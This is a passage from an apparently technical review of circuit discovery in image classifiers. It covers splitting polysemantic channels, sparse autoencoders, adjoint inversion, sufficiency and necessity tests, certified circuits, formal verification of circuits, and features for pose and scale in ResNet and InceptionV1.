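An earlier method clustered the images by the activations in the channel's own layer. These activations reflect everything in the picture, including things that channel *k* ignores. For example, one channel in ResNet-101 responds to vegetation on the horizon. The photographs that activate it most also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations a lot but change the contributions to this channel much less.

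Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the channels just before the output layer in three ResNets. In ResNet-50, it separated lipstick from boars, printed letters from orcas, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To measure the separation across all channels, they cropped each image to the part that activates the channel and used CLIP to measure the distances between crops. A good split has small distances within clusters and large distances between them. PURE did better than clustering by activations in all three networks for every number of clusters from two to five. On ResNet-101, it came close to clustering the crops with DINOv2, a large vision network used as the ideal for visual similarity. By the CLIP measure, a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels became noticeably purer when split in two, and most of the others seem to have one main meaning already.

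However, CLIP can separate images that a channel responds to for the same reason. Channel 271 appears to respond to triangles, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in different clusters. Dreyer and colleagues point this out and ask whether a split should follow what looks different to people or what is different to the network. The second seems right for circuits, in which case a test based on CLIP will sometimes give a correct split a worse score. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test the virtual channels on people.

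The cost in computation is small, a partial backward pass for each image, and nothing needs training. The other limitations matter more:

- The user chooses the number of clusters, and *k*-means always returns that many. It will split a pure channel in two, and it will leave two meanings together in a channel that has three.
- The clusters come from the 100 strongest responses, so moderate activations are missing here as well.
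- An image with a cat in front of a car has contributions from both circuits, but the method assigns it to one.
- The channels in the layer below may be polysemantic too.

PURE also can't merge the parts of a feature that is spread over several channels. If the car feature is spread over ten dog channels, PURE can at best produce ten virtual channels for cars instead of one.

### Sparse autoencoders

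A sparse autoencoder gives up the channels as units and learns new directions for the whole layer. It takes the activations of all *n* channels at one position as a vector *a* and passes them through a hidden layer that is usually much wider than *n*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea + c), \qquad \hat a = Dz + b$$

The columns of *D* are the learned directions, and $z_m$ is the amount of direction *m* in the activations. Training adjusts *E*, *D* and the constants *b* and *c* on a large number of activations to minimise

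$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_m z_m$$

while the length of each direction stays at 1. The first term asks for an accurate copy of the activations. The second charges for every direction in use, which favours descriptions with few of them. Other versions enforce sparsity differently, for example by keeping only the largest few values of *z*.

In the toy example, a photograph of a car gives the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder can represent this as one terrier plus one hound, with a penalty of 2λ, or as a single direction halfway between them, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Because the second penalty is smaller, the autoencoder will learn a direction for cars if they are common enough, even though no single channel stands for them. In a circuit diagram, one node for that direction would then represent the car feature that is spread across the two channels.

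But a photograph of a terrier and a hound also gives (1, 1). The autoencoder will represent it as a car too, because it can't recover a distinction that the activations don't contain.

Researchers have used autoencoders to look for object features as well as for InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. The method does not guarantee clean features. It can split a continuous feature, such as the orientation of a curve, into many directions, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among learned features. A person or a program still has to label each direction from pictures. This has the same difficulties as labeling channels, and there are more directions than channels to label.

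Autoencoders can also be large relative to the network. For a layer of 512 channels, an autoencoder with 4,096 directions has about 4.2 million weights, while all of GoogLeNet has 6.8 million parameters. Extracting a circuit through ten layers requires training ten autoencoders and choosing a width and a λ for each, and different choices can give different features.

The copy is never perfect either, partly because the penalty shrinks the values of *z*. If the activations are exactly twice one direction, training minimises $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With λ = 0.4, *z* is 1.8 instead of 2. Such errors add up when one replaces several layers with their copies, so a circuit of learned directions describes an approximation of the network.

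Finally, the connections become less direct. The weight from direction *m* in one layer to direction *n* in the next is

$$V_{mn}(d) = \sum_i\sum_j D_{im}\,K_{ij}(d)\,E_{nj}$$

where *D* belongs to the first layer's autoencoder and *E* to the second's. This multiplies through the second layer as if it had no ReLU, like the published diagrams that multiplied through InceptionV1's bottlenecks, and it can hide a connection for the same reason. Gradients on actual images avoid the problem, but then the edge depends on the images again.

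### Does a channel hold a part or a whole scene?

Giving a channel a label such as "wheel" assumes that the channel carries information about one part of the picture. The preprint *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) argues instead that each channel late in a network retains the whole scene.

Adjoint inversion draws a picture for one channel and one photograph. It starts with the channel's activation map, sets all other channels in that layer to zero, and runs the signal backwards through the network to the pixels. Without corrections, the result is

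$$V_j = \nabla_x\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_p a_j(p;x)^2$$

which shows how each pixel would have to change to make the channel more active. These raw pictures are very noisy. Shu therefore adds a correction at the boundary of each stage and at the input. It subtracts each map's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Only these two numbers per map need training, and the training objective is that the weighted sum of the channels' pictures should match the photograph.

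In four convolutional networks, pictures from single late channels show both the animal and its surroundings, but differ in colour, texture and emphasis. Shu measured the share of the energy (the sum of squared values) in all the channels' pictures that lies along one shared picture. This share was 77% for photographs of birds in ConvNeXt-Base and 96% for pets in ResNet-50, compared with at most 15% and 20% for scrambled controls.

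Shu then combined the pictures using the weights of the correct class. For the birds, the channels with positive weights gave one combined picture and those with negative weights gave another, each with 42.5% of its energy on the bird. When Shu added the two, the share rose to 72%, because the background appears in both with opposite signs and cancels. For example, if the positive channels give 5 on the bird and 4 on the background, and the negative ones give −3 and −4, the sum is 2 on the bird and 0 on the background.

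The pictures are weak evidence about what a channel represents, although this is an interesting account of how a classifier could ignore the background. The signal passes through all the earlier layers on its way back to the pixels. In a ReLU network, an earlier channel lets the signal through only at positions where that channel was active, and those positions follow the outlines of the scene regardless of which late channel the signal started from. The corrections add to this effect by bringing every map to a similar contrast, so an earlier channel that barely feeds the late one can leave almost as strong a trace as one that feeds it heavily. Some of the scene that the pictures share may therefore come from passing the signal back through the earlier layers.

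Shu's own controls partly support this concern. On a scale where 1 means a picture's energy is spread evenly over the image, the birds scored 0.89 with trained corrections and 0.87 with untrained ones. So the spread doesn't come from training, although only the trained version produces pictures that resemble the photograph. When Shu added a mild penalty for spread-out pictures, the birds' score fell to 0.74 and the match with the photograph improved, but for the pets the same penalty made the match slightly worse.

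The one experiment that changes the network suggests that channels have local preferences. Shu took one photograph of a Birman cat, ranked the channels by the share of their picture's energy on the tail, and removed channels in that order on all test images of Birmans. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 when the order was random. The channels are evidently not interchangeable, but showing that the important ones detect tails would also require hiding the tail and checking whether they respond less.

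In their 2021 human study, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar test on InceptionV1 by covering a square of each photograph. They compared a channel's activation when the square was placed where it lowered activation most and where it lowered it least, and expressed the difference as a share of the activation on the uncovered photograph. The difference varied widely. For some channels and photographs, the activation depended heavily on one patch, as a label like "wheel" would suggest, while for others the position of the square hardly mattered.

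## How is a finished circuit tested, and would other images give the same one?

Labels describe a circuit's channels one at a time, so a circuit can have a plausible label on every channel and still fail when run. Researchers therefore also test the whole circuit by replacing the activations of some parts of the network and measuring what the rest can do. The result depends on the images in the test, and the circuit itself depends on the images in the concept dataset.

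### Four tests

Let *G* be the full network, *C* the circuit, and *B*(*S*) the measured behaviour when the parts in *S* run normally and the rest have replacement values. For a minivan circuit, *B* might be the network's accuracy on photographs of minivans.

| Test | A circuit passes if | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | *B*(*C*) is close to *B*(*G*) | These parts can produce the behaviour without the others |
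| Necessity | *B*(*G* without *C*) is far below *B*(*G*) | The other parts can't produce it without these |
| Minimality | Removing more of *C* lowers *B* | The circuit has no parts to spare |
| Specificity | The circuit affects this behaviour and leaves others alone | The circuit serves this class, rather than recognition in general |

Some useless circuits pass one of these tests. The full network is sufficient for every class, and the 64 channels in the first layer of a ResNet are necessary for every class, so neither is specific to minivans. Redundancy can also make a good circuit fail. If either of two wheel channels is enough, a circuit with one of them may be sufficient but not necessary. Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits in language models fail strict tests of both properties.

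*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" and illustrates them with a toy network of six units. Its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1. Unit 1 copies $x_2$, units 2 and 3 copy $x_1$, units 4 and 5 are 1 if exactly one input is 1, and unit 6 is always 0. Units 2 and 3 are always equal, as are units 4 and 5, so neither pair affects whether the count is odd, and the output always equals $x_2$. Removing a unit means setting it to 0.

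| Kind of minimality | Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a unit whose removal breaks the circuit | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer units | Unit 1 |

An algorithm that removes one unit at a time, and keeps a removal only if the output stays the same, can stop far too early. Here it removes unit 6 and then can't remove any of the other five, although unit 1 alone would give the same output.

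Hadad and colleagues prove that this simple algorithm reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. That condition does not hold in general when a circuit counts as working if it meets a fixed accuracy threshold. When Anani and colleagues enlarged their circuits, accuracy rose and then fell, so some circuits that met such a threshold would fall below it after gaining channels.

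Under the same condition, one can also calculate a minimum size for any working circuit. If removing a group of parts breaks the full network, every working circuit must contain at least one part of that group. A working circuit is therefore at least as large as the smallest set that contains a part from every such group. In some of Hadad and colleagues' experiments, the simple algorithm found a circuit of exactly this size, so no smaller working circuit existed.

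### Random circuits as a control

Removing any large set of channels harms a network, and keeping any large set may preserve some of its accuracy. A circuit's score therefore means little without the scores of random circuits of the same size. The random circuits should also have the same number of channels in each layer as the circuit being tested, because 100 channels are 39% of the first residual stage in ResNet-101 but 5% of the last.

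*Seeing Through Circuits*, the study of vision transformers, shows how much this control can matter. In one benchmark, CLIP has to find the right caption for a picture, and some wrong captions have words for weapons inserted. CLIP ranked such a caption among its top results for 11.7% of harmless pictures. When the researchers subtracted directions associated with weapons from the activations along a circuit for assault rifles, the rate fell to 5.2%. Doing the same along an equal number of random edges lowered it to 9.1%, so about two fifths of the improvement did not depend on which edges were chosen. Circuits for revolvers and rifles gave similar results.

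In the paper's experiments on attacks that use misleading text in pictures, the control gave stronger support for the circuits. Intervening on edges outside the circuit made the attacks less effective only when it also seriously damaged the network.

Random circuits are still an easy standard to beat, since many of their channels are inactive anyway.

### Pictures without the object

A test that uses only pictures of the target object can't measure a circuit's false positives. A test for minivans should therefore include pictures of pickups and other similar vehicles, and report both how often the circuit recognises a minivan and how often it detects one that isn't there.

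*Seeing Through Circuits* uses the closest comparison for a photograph, a copy in which a program has replaced only the object with plausible background (inpainting). For each class, the extraction uses 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. To test each edge, it replaces the edge's activation with the one from the edited copy, then permanently removes the edge if the class score changes little.

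Because the background stays the same, the extraction tends to leave out edges that carry only information about the road, even if the network uses roads as evidence for cars. Keeping the background fixed suits a researcher who wants to know how the object affects the prediction, but it would be the wrong choice for testing whether the network relies on the background.

The replacement also changes what sufficiency means. The edges outside the circuit carry activations from the edited copy, including those for the background, so the circuit only needs to supply what the object adds. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges recovered nearly all the accuracy. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero would be a harsher test because it also removes the background, so the 10% figure isn't comparable with the circuit sizes of Anani and colleagues.

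These accuracies also come from images of the circuit's own class. As a partial check on specificity, the researchers merged the circuits for two classes and tested the merged circuit on images of both. Merged circuits could generally tell the two classes apart without further training, which a circuit that always gave the same answer could not do.

### A vote over random subsets of the images

Certified Circuits, a method by Anani and colleagues, addresses the concern that a slightly different concept dataset would give a different circuit. It runs any chosen extraction algorithm on many random subsets of the images and keeps the channels that nearly all the runs select.

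1. Start with the concept dataset, in the main experiments 50 photographs of one ImageNet class. Delete each photograph with probability $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which leaves 20 on average.
2. Run the ordinary extraction on the remaining photographs. In the main experiments, this ranks the channels by relevance and keeps the top share in each residual stage.
3. Repeat the first two steps 1,000 times and record the share of runs $p_j$ that select channel *j*.
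4. With a threshold τ of 0.95, certify the channel as "in" if $p_j > \tau$ and as "out" if $1 - p_j > \tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the channels that are "in", so abstaining on a channel has the same practical effect as leaving it out, although it means something different.

Here is an invented example for a circuit that recognises watches. Suppose a channel needs an average contribution above 1 to be selected.

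| Channel | Contribution on the 50 photographs | Average | Share of runs that select it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | 1.5 on every photograph | 1.5 | 100% | In |
| Wrist | 100 on one photograph, 0 on the rest | 2 | 40% | Abstain |
| Goldfish | 0 on every photograph | 0 | 0% | Out |

An ordinary ranking would put the wrist channel first because of one unusual photograph. The vote removes the channel because that photograph is missing from 60% of the subsets. The vote generally favours channels that contribute consistently over those that contribute a lot on a few photographs.

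The 1,000 runs only estimate the true share, so Anani and colleagues use a statistical test with an overall error probability of 0.1%, corrected for testing 3,840 channels at once. In practice, a channel needs about 98% of the votes to pass the 95% threshold.

Certifying a circuit takes little computing time. A channel's relevance on one photograph doesn't depend on which other photographs are in the subset, so the program computes it once and reuses it. Computing an ordinary circuit took 1.0 second per class, and a certified one took 2.4 seconds.

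### How many images can change?

The method also comes with a guarantee for a number *r* of edits to the concept dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one image:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the numerator is log 0.55 = −0.598 and the denominator is log 0.6 = −0.511. Their ratio is 1.17, so *r* = 1. The guarantee for the main vision results therefore covers a change to one photograph out of 50.

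The reason for the formula is that an edit can only affect subsets that contain the edited image. If someone replaces one photograph, the old and the new one would each be missing from 60% of the subsets. Those subsets, and the circuits they give, are the same as before. The vote for a channel can therefore change by at most 40 percentage points, for example from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. With *r* edits, the share of unaffected subsets is $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A majority is safe as long as

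$$\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge 0.5$$

and solving this for *r* gives the formula. Two edits would leave only 36% of the subsets unaffected, and the vote could fall from 95% to 31%.

The value of *r* depends only on τ and $p_{\text{del}}$, which the researcher chooses, while the data determine which channels pass. Raising τ hardly increases *r*. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, even a τ of nearly 1 gives *r* = 1. Deleting more images does increase *r*, but it requires a larger dataset. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$ and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers 59 edits, but most subsets of a 50-photograph dataset would contain one image or none. Anani and colleagues found that accuracy fell noticeably in that case. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with this guarantee did better than ordinary ones on all five sets of test images.

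The proof in the appendix doesn't fully establish the published theorem. Under the theorem, a certified channel stays certified on every dataset within *r* edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side. Suppose a channel has 99% of the votes, and someone adds a photograph that removes the channel from the selection in every subset containing that photograph. The photograph is missing from 60% of the subsets, so the channel keeps 0.6 × 99%, or about 59%, of the votes. That is still a majority, but a second run of the method would abstain and drop the channel from the circuit.

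The proof establishes that, within *r* edits, no certified channel loses its majority. The circuit can still gain channels, because an edit may lift one from just below the threshold to just above it. So the proof does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the circuit "provably remains unchanged".

### Results on ResNet-101

Anani and colleagues tested the certified circuits in the same way as the ordinary ones described earlier, using the same 100 ImageNet classes and setting all channels outside the circuit to zero. They also used ImageNet-C, from which they chose a mild blur, and ImageNet-O, which shows objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. OOD-CV covers only six classes. They measured a circuit's size as the share of channels that remain, averaged over the stages.

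| Test images | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

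The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate in every row. They also did better than circuits chosen by a plain majority of the same 1,000 runs, which did better than ordinary circuits. The strict threshold therefore helps beyond the effect of averaging over many runs. But a third of ResNet-101's channels is still over a thousand, far too many for a person to study one by one.

The improvement also depends on how the extraction scores the channels. On ImageNet-A, certification raised accuracy by 34 percentage points when channels were scored by relevance, 16 points (from 20% to 36%) when scored by activation, and 4 points (from 24% to 28%) when scored by rank. On ImageNet, the gain with activation or rank was only 1 or 2 points. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits had peak accuracies within about two points of each other on all five sets.

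### Accuracy without false alarms

The most surprising result is on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, where the circuits score 94% and the full network only 7%, even though the circuits are made of the network's own channels. The circuits may do better because they keep the good evidence for a class and leave out distractions. But each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class, so a bias towards that class would also raise its score.

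The test may be biased because it counts correct detections but not false alarms. For example, a minivan circuit that drops a channel for pickup beds recognises more minivans but also labels more pickups as minivans. Setting the channels outside the circuit to zero also removes much of the evidence for the 999 rival classes. Andrade and Konkle avoided both problems in their AlexNet study by taking the rival scores from the full network and subtracting false alarms.

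The appendices of Certified Circuits compare scoring methods, random seeds, larger guarantees and the majority vote, but they give no false-positive rate and no results for random circuits or for circuits run on photographs of other classes. Running each of the 100 circuits on the photographs of the other 99 classes would be a direct test, using images the researchers already had.

Two other choices make the accuracies look better. The ImageNet test uses the same 50 photographs per class as the extraction, so that row doesn't measure performance on new photographs. And for every row, Anani and colleagues report the circuit size that scored highest on that row's test set. This helps both ordinary and certified circuits, so it affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between them.

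None of the objects in ImageNet-O belongs to an ImageNet class, so it isn't clear what counts as a correct answer, and the paper doesn't explain. If "correct" means naming the class that a classifier typically mistakes the object for, then 98% is a false-alarm rate, and a lower number would be better.

The comparison shows that certified circuits favour their own class more reliably than ordinary circuits do, and use fewer channels. This isn't evidence that they can tell that class from others, but none of this shows that the circuits are bad.

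### Teeth, birds and wrists

Anani and colleagues also looked at what the vote removes. For the class "African crocodile", the certified circuit kept a channel for teeth, while the vote on a bird channel in the ordinary circuit ended in an abstention. For "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials. The channels that the vote dropped from the ordinary circuit responded mainly to hands, wrists and patterns with no obvious connection to watches. Without them, the watch circuit was 26% more accurate and 34% smaller.

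People assigned these labels by looking at the images that activate each channel most, so the labels have the usual weaknesses of that method. The pattern is still what one would expect from the vote. Only some photographs of watches show a wrist, so the wrist channel's place in the circuit depends on which photographs are in the subset.

But the vote can't remove a misleading feature that appears in every photograph. If all 50 pictures of cars also show a road, a road channel can contribute steadily to the class score and be selected for every subset, because deleting photographs doesn't create a picture of a car without a road. A stable circuit can therefore depend on the background, and Anani and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that certified circuits provably reflect the concept rather than artefacts of the dataset. Inpainted copies address this case directly and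 could be combined with the vote.

To test stability beyond the guarantee, Anani and colleagues extracted circuits again from the four other sets of images and measured how much each one overlapped with the ImageNet circuit. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones. The gain was 100% on OOD-CV and 85% on ImageNet-A, while results on ImageNet-O varied widely for both kinds of circuit. Size does not explain the gain, because smaller circuits would overlap less by chance. This test is better evidence of stability than a guarantee for one photograph, because it replaced every photograph.

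They also repeated the procedure 40 times on the same photographs, with different random deletions each time, and found an average overlap of 0.973. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a precise vote, but not whether other photographs would give the same circuit.

### Guarantees for small changes to a picture

Hadad and colleagues offer a guarantee of another kind. They take particular pictures and prove that a circuit agrees with the full network on every slightly altered version of them. For a picture *x*, the requirement is

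$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

where $f_G$ is the output of the full network, $f_C$ is the output of the circuit with fixed values in place of the other parts, δ is the permitted difference, and ε limits how much the pixels may change.

There are infinitely many altered pictures, so running the network on samples can't prove that a circuit's output stays within δ of the network's on all of them. Suppose a channel computes ReLU(*u* − 0.9) and feeds the output with a weight of 1. On the original picture *u* is 0.8, so the channel is inactive and removing it changes nothing. If small changes to the pixels can raise *u* to 1.0, the channel's value can reach 0.1. With δ = 0.05, a circuit without this channel then fails the requirement, although it matches the network exactly on the original picture.

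Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on the outputs a network can produce over a range of inputs. They connect the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, so that the verifier can calculate a limit on the difference between the two outputs. They then go through the parts one at a time and remove a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement.

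They compared this with the same algorithm using ordinary runs on sampled pictures. The experiments covered small colour pictures (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Each robustness figure comes from 100 circuits. They measured circuit size in neurons for MNIST and in filters for the other datasets.

| Images | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, verifier | Size, sampling | Size, verifier | Time per circuit, verifier |
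|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The algorithm guarantees the 100% because it only makes removals that the verifier can approve. The low numbers are more informative. Most circuits found by sampling fail on some image close to the ones that produced them, and adding one to three parts on average was enough to prevent this.

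A second guarantee requires the circuit to agree with the network when the other parts are replaced with any values they could take on a range of inputs, not just with zeros or averages. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits extracted with zeros met this requirement, compared with 33.3% of those extracted with averages, even though the circuits were about the same size.

The method is hard to scale. The circuits all have at most a few dozen parts, yet a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes for the first guarantee and 90 minutes for the second. A pass through ResNet-101, a much larger network, would need a separate proof for each of 3,840 channels. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, but expect the method to apply more widely as verifiers improve.

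Even an unlimited verifier would not show whether other images give the same circuit, which is the question Certified Circuits addresses. The verifier's guarantee is for one finished circuit and covers tiny changes to given pictures. A different photograph of a minivan lies far outside that range, and the algorithm might well return a different circuit for it.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

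The toy network with six units has more than one valid circuit. Unit 1 alone produces the right output, as do units 2 and 4 together and units 3 and 5 together. These circuits share no units, and nothing about the network's behaviour favours one of them as the true explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit would select unit 1, but size can't decide between the two pairs, which do exactly the same thing.

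Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that this problem is common in small models. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that several circuits, and several interpretations of them, met the usual criteria. Méloux and colleagues also found, in separate work on language models, that rewording the prompts changed the circuits markedly even though the task stayed the same (cited by Anani and colleagues).

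Vision transformers show similar variation. For each of ten classes, *Seeing Through Circuits* extracted 20 circuits, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. Two circuits for the same class typically had an overlap between 0.6 and 0.8. A stable core of 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges from attention heads, which convolutional networks lack, varied most. Related classes, such as dog breeds, shared much more of their cores than unrelated classes did, so the cores reflect something about the classes.

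If several circuits fit, a diagram of one may reflect chance details of how it was extracted. Makou and colleagues argue that the differences can be harmless, because circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. In their copying experiment, the circuits extracted for rare tokens (words or parts of words) were larger than those for common tokens. A researcher who compared only the diagrams would have concluded that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

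Other tests did not support that conclusion. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. Internal activations from one group could replace those from another without disrupting the copying. Repeated extractions with the same kind of token also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, circuits again differed in structure but worked across all the groups.

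A test that finds no difference might be too weak to find one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same tests then detected the difference. The tests didn't cover individual token positions or features inside a component, so the models could still specialise at those levels.

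They also found that how a circuit is run can hide such problems. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including those the extraction rejected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Tests of channel circuits in image classifiers, such as those by Anani and colleagues, have a similar weakness because they keep every connection between two selected channels.

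The evidence for one shared mechanism comes entirely from language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* also attributes the variation in its circuits to redundancy, but it didn't test this by exchanging activations between them. Some of the variation must instead be noise from small samples, because the overlap grew steadily as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128. To test for a shared mechanism in a convolutional classifier, one could extract two minivan circuits from separate sets of photographs, run each on the other set and on pictures of other vehicles, and check whether both respond the same way when the wheels or windows are hidden.

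Redundancy also creates a problem for the vote in Certified Circuits. Suppose two interchangeable wheel channels have almost equal scores, and a layer's circuit has room for only one of them. Every subset of photographs selects one or the other, so each channel gets about half the votes and the method abstains on both. The certified circuit then has no wheel channel, although each of the 1,000 ordinary circuits had one. Counting how often at least one channel of a similar pair appears would fix this case, but the researcher would first have to find out which channels are interchangeable.

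## What features do published circuits show behind the detection of objects?

Published circuits contain channels for parts, poses, textures, backgrounds and objects that often appear beside the target. The weakest evidence for these features is pictures that activate a channel. Connections between channels are stronger evidence, because they show that the network can use one feature to compute another. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers remove a feature from the picture or the network and measure the effect on the output.

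By this standard, some of the best-supported features are not part of the object. For example, switching off channels for petals changed a network's predictions of "bee". The evidence for the windows and wheels behind the car detector, and for the left-facing and right-facing dog heads, comes mainly from the network's connections. An intervention supports tolerance to changes of size, but the effect is small.

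### Pose and body parts in InceptionV1

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used sparse autoencoders to search for features in the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, whose parallel branches have different kernel sizes. The autoencoders learned 16 times as many directions as the layer has channels. At each position, they kept the 32 largest values and set the rest to zero.

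The features in the 5 by 5 branches change with depth. In mixed4a they are complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b they are mostly animals in a particular pose or place, such as facing left or right, or on one side of the picture. Mixed4c has some pose features and some general animal features, while mixed4d and mixed4e have features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d are mostly in a 1 by 1 branch.

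A feature that seems to detect an animal on the left of the picture may instead respond to an animal to the left of whatever position the feature is computed for. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so apart from effects at the border, it responds to a pattern in the same way on either side of the picture.

Bozoukov also presents a small circuit in which two mixed4b features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, feed a mixed4c feature for animals' faces. That feature feeds three in mixed4d, one for fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. As in the dog-head circuit, the first step combines features for separate poses into one that responds regardless of pose. The evidence is mostly examples, and Bozoukov does not test whether the circuit affects a class score.

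The claim that these features concentrate in one branch is harder to judge. The face feature has about 40% of its norm in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 64 of mixed4c's 512 channels. Bozoukov doesn't specify whether this is the branch's share of the squared norm or the length of the branch's part divided by the total length. By the first measure, a random direction would have 12.5% in the branch, so 40% would be a clear concentration. By the second, a random direction would have about 35%, so 40% would be close to chance.

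The training data are also weighted towards objects. The autoencoders were trained on only the ten positions with the largest activations in each photograph, because most other positions show background. This saves computing time, but the network may have background features even if none appear in the results.

### Tolerance to changes of size in ResNet-18

A classifier has to recognise a car that fills the picture as well as one in the distance. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, proposes that skip connections help with this. A block adds each input channel to the same channel of its convolutions' output:

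$$\mathrm{Post} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{In} + \mathrm{Pre})$$

The convolutions' output usually depends on a larger area of the image than the block's input does. If In responds to a small version of a pattern and Pre to a large version, Post responds to both. For example, if In is 3 for small spots and 0 for large ones, and Pre is 0 for small spots and 3 for large ones, Post is 3 for either size.

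To find such channels, Longon optimised one image to activate In, $x_{\text{In}}$, and another to activate Pre, $x_{\text{Pre}}$. A channel counts as tolerant to size if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{Pre}(x_{\text{In}})\big) < \mathrm{Pre}\big(S(x_{\text{In}})\big), \qquad \frac{2}{3} < \frac{\mathrm{Post}(x_{\text{In}})}{\mathrm{Post}(x_{\text{Pre}})} < \frac{3}{2}$$

Here *S* crops an image to its middle and enlarges the crop to twice the scale. The first condition requires that enlarging the pattern that most activates the input channel makes Pre more active. The second requires that Post respond about equally to the original and enlarged images.

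Of the seven blocks Longon examined, two intermediate blocks had 23 and 46 channels that passed, about 18% of the channels in each. Two other blocks had six and two, and the remaining three had none. The passing channels respond to things like oriented cylinders, a spotted texture and a complex curve.

The conditions are fairly loose, so a channel could pass even if it detects two unrelated things. For example, Pre might respond mainly to car fronts, with a value of 5, but also rise from 0 to 0.1 when a pattern of spots gets larger, while In responds to spots with a value of 5. This is unlikely for the clearest examples, because their optimised images show similar patterns at two sizes.

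Longon then replaced the activations of the passing channels in each of the two intermediate blocks with their averages and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by five different amounts. For comparison, he did the same with equal numbers of other channels. Relative to this control, replacing the passing channels reduced accuracy more on enlarged photographs than on the originals. The difference was small but appeared at every enlargement in both blocks. Enlarging a photograph also crops away the surroundings, so some of the effect may come from the loss of context rather than the change in size.

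### What a channel represents and what it contributes

A channel can be very active and still have little effect on the class score. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to separate activity from effect. A unit's receptive field is what activates it, and its projective field is how it affects the output. Its contribution depends on both. For example, a channel that responds to dogs may raise the score for "terrier" and lower the score for "minivan".

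They measured contributions in ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they applied integrated gradients with ten steps to the score of the network's top-ranked class. In every layer they studied, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, and this concentration increased with depth.

Contributions can also be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU. In early layers, a channel that raises the score a lot at some positions tends to lower it a lot at others. For example, an edge channel might raise the minivan score along a wheel and lower it along a fence. The link between a channel's positive and negative contributions weakens in later layers, so the channel's overall effect becomes easier to describe as either positive or negative.

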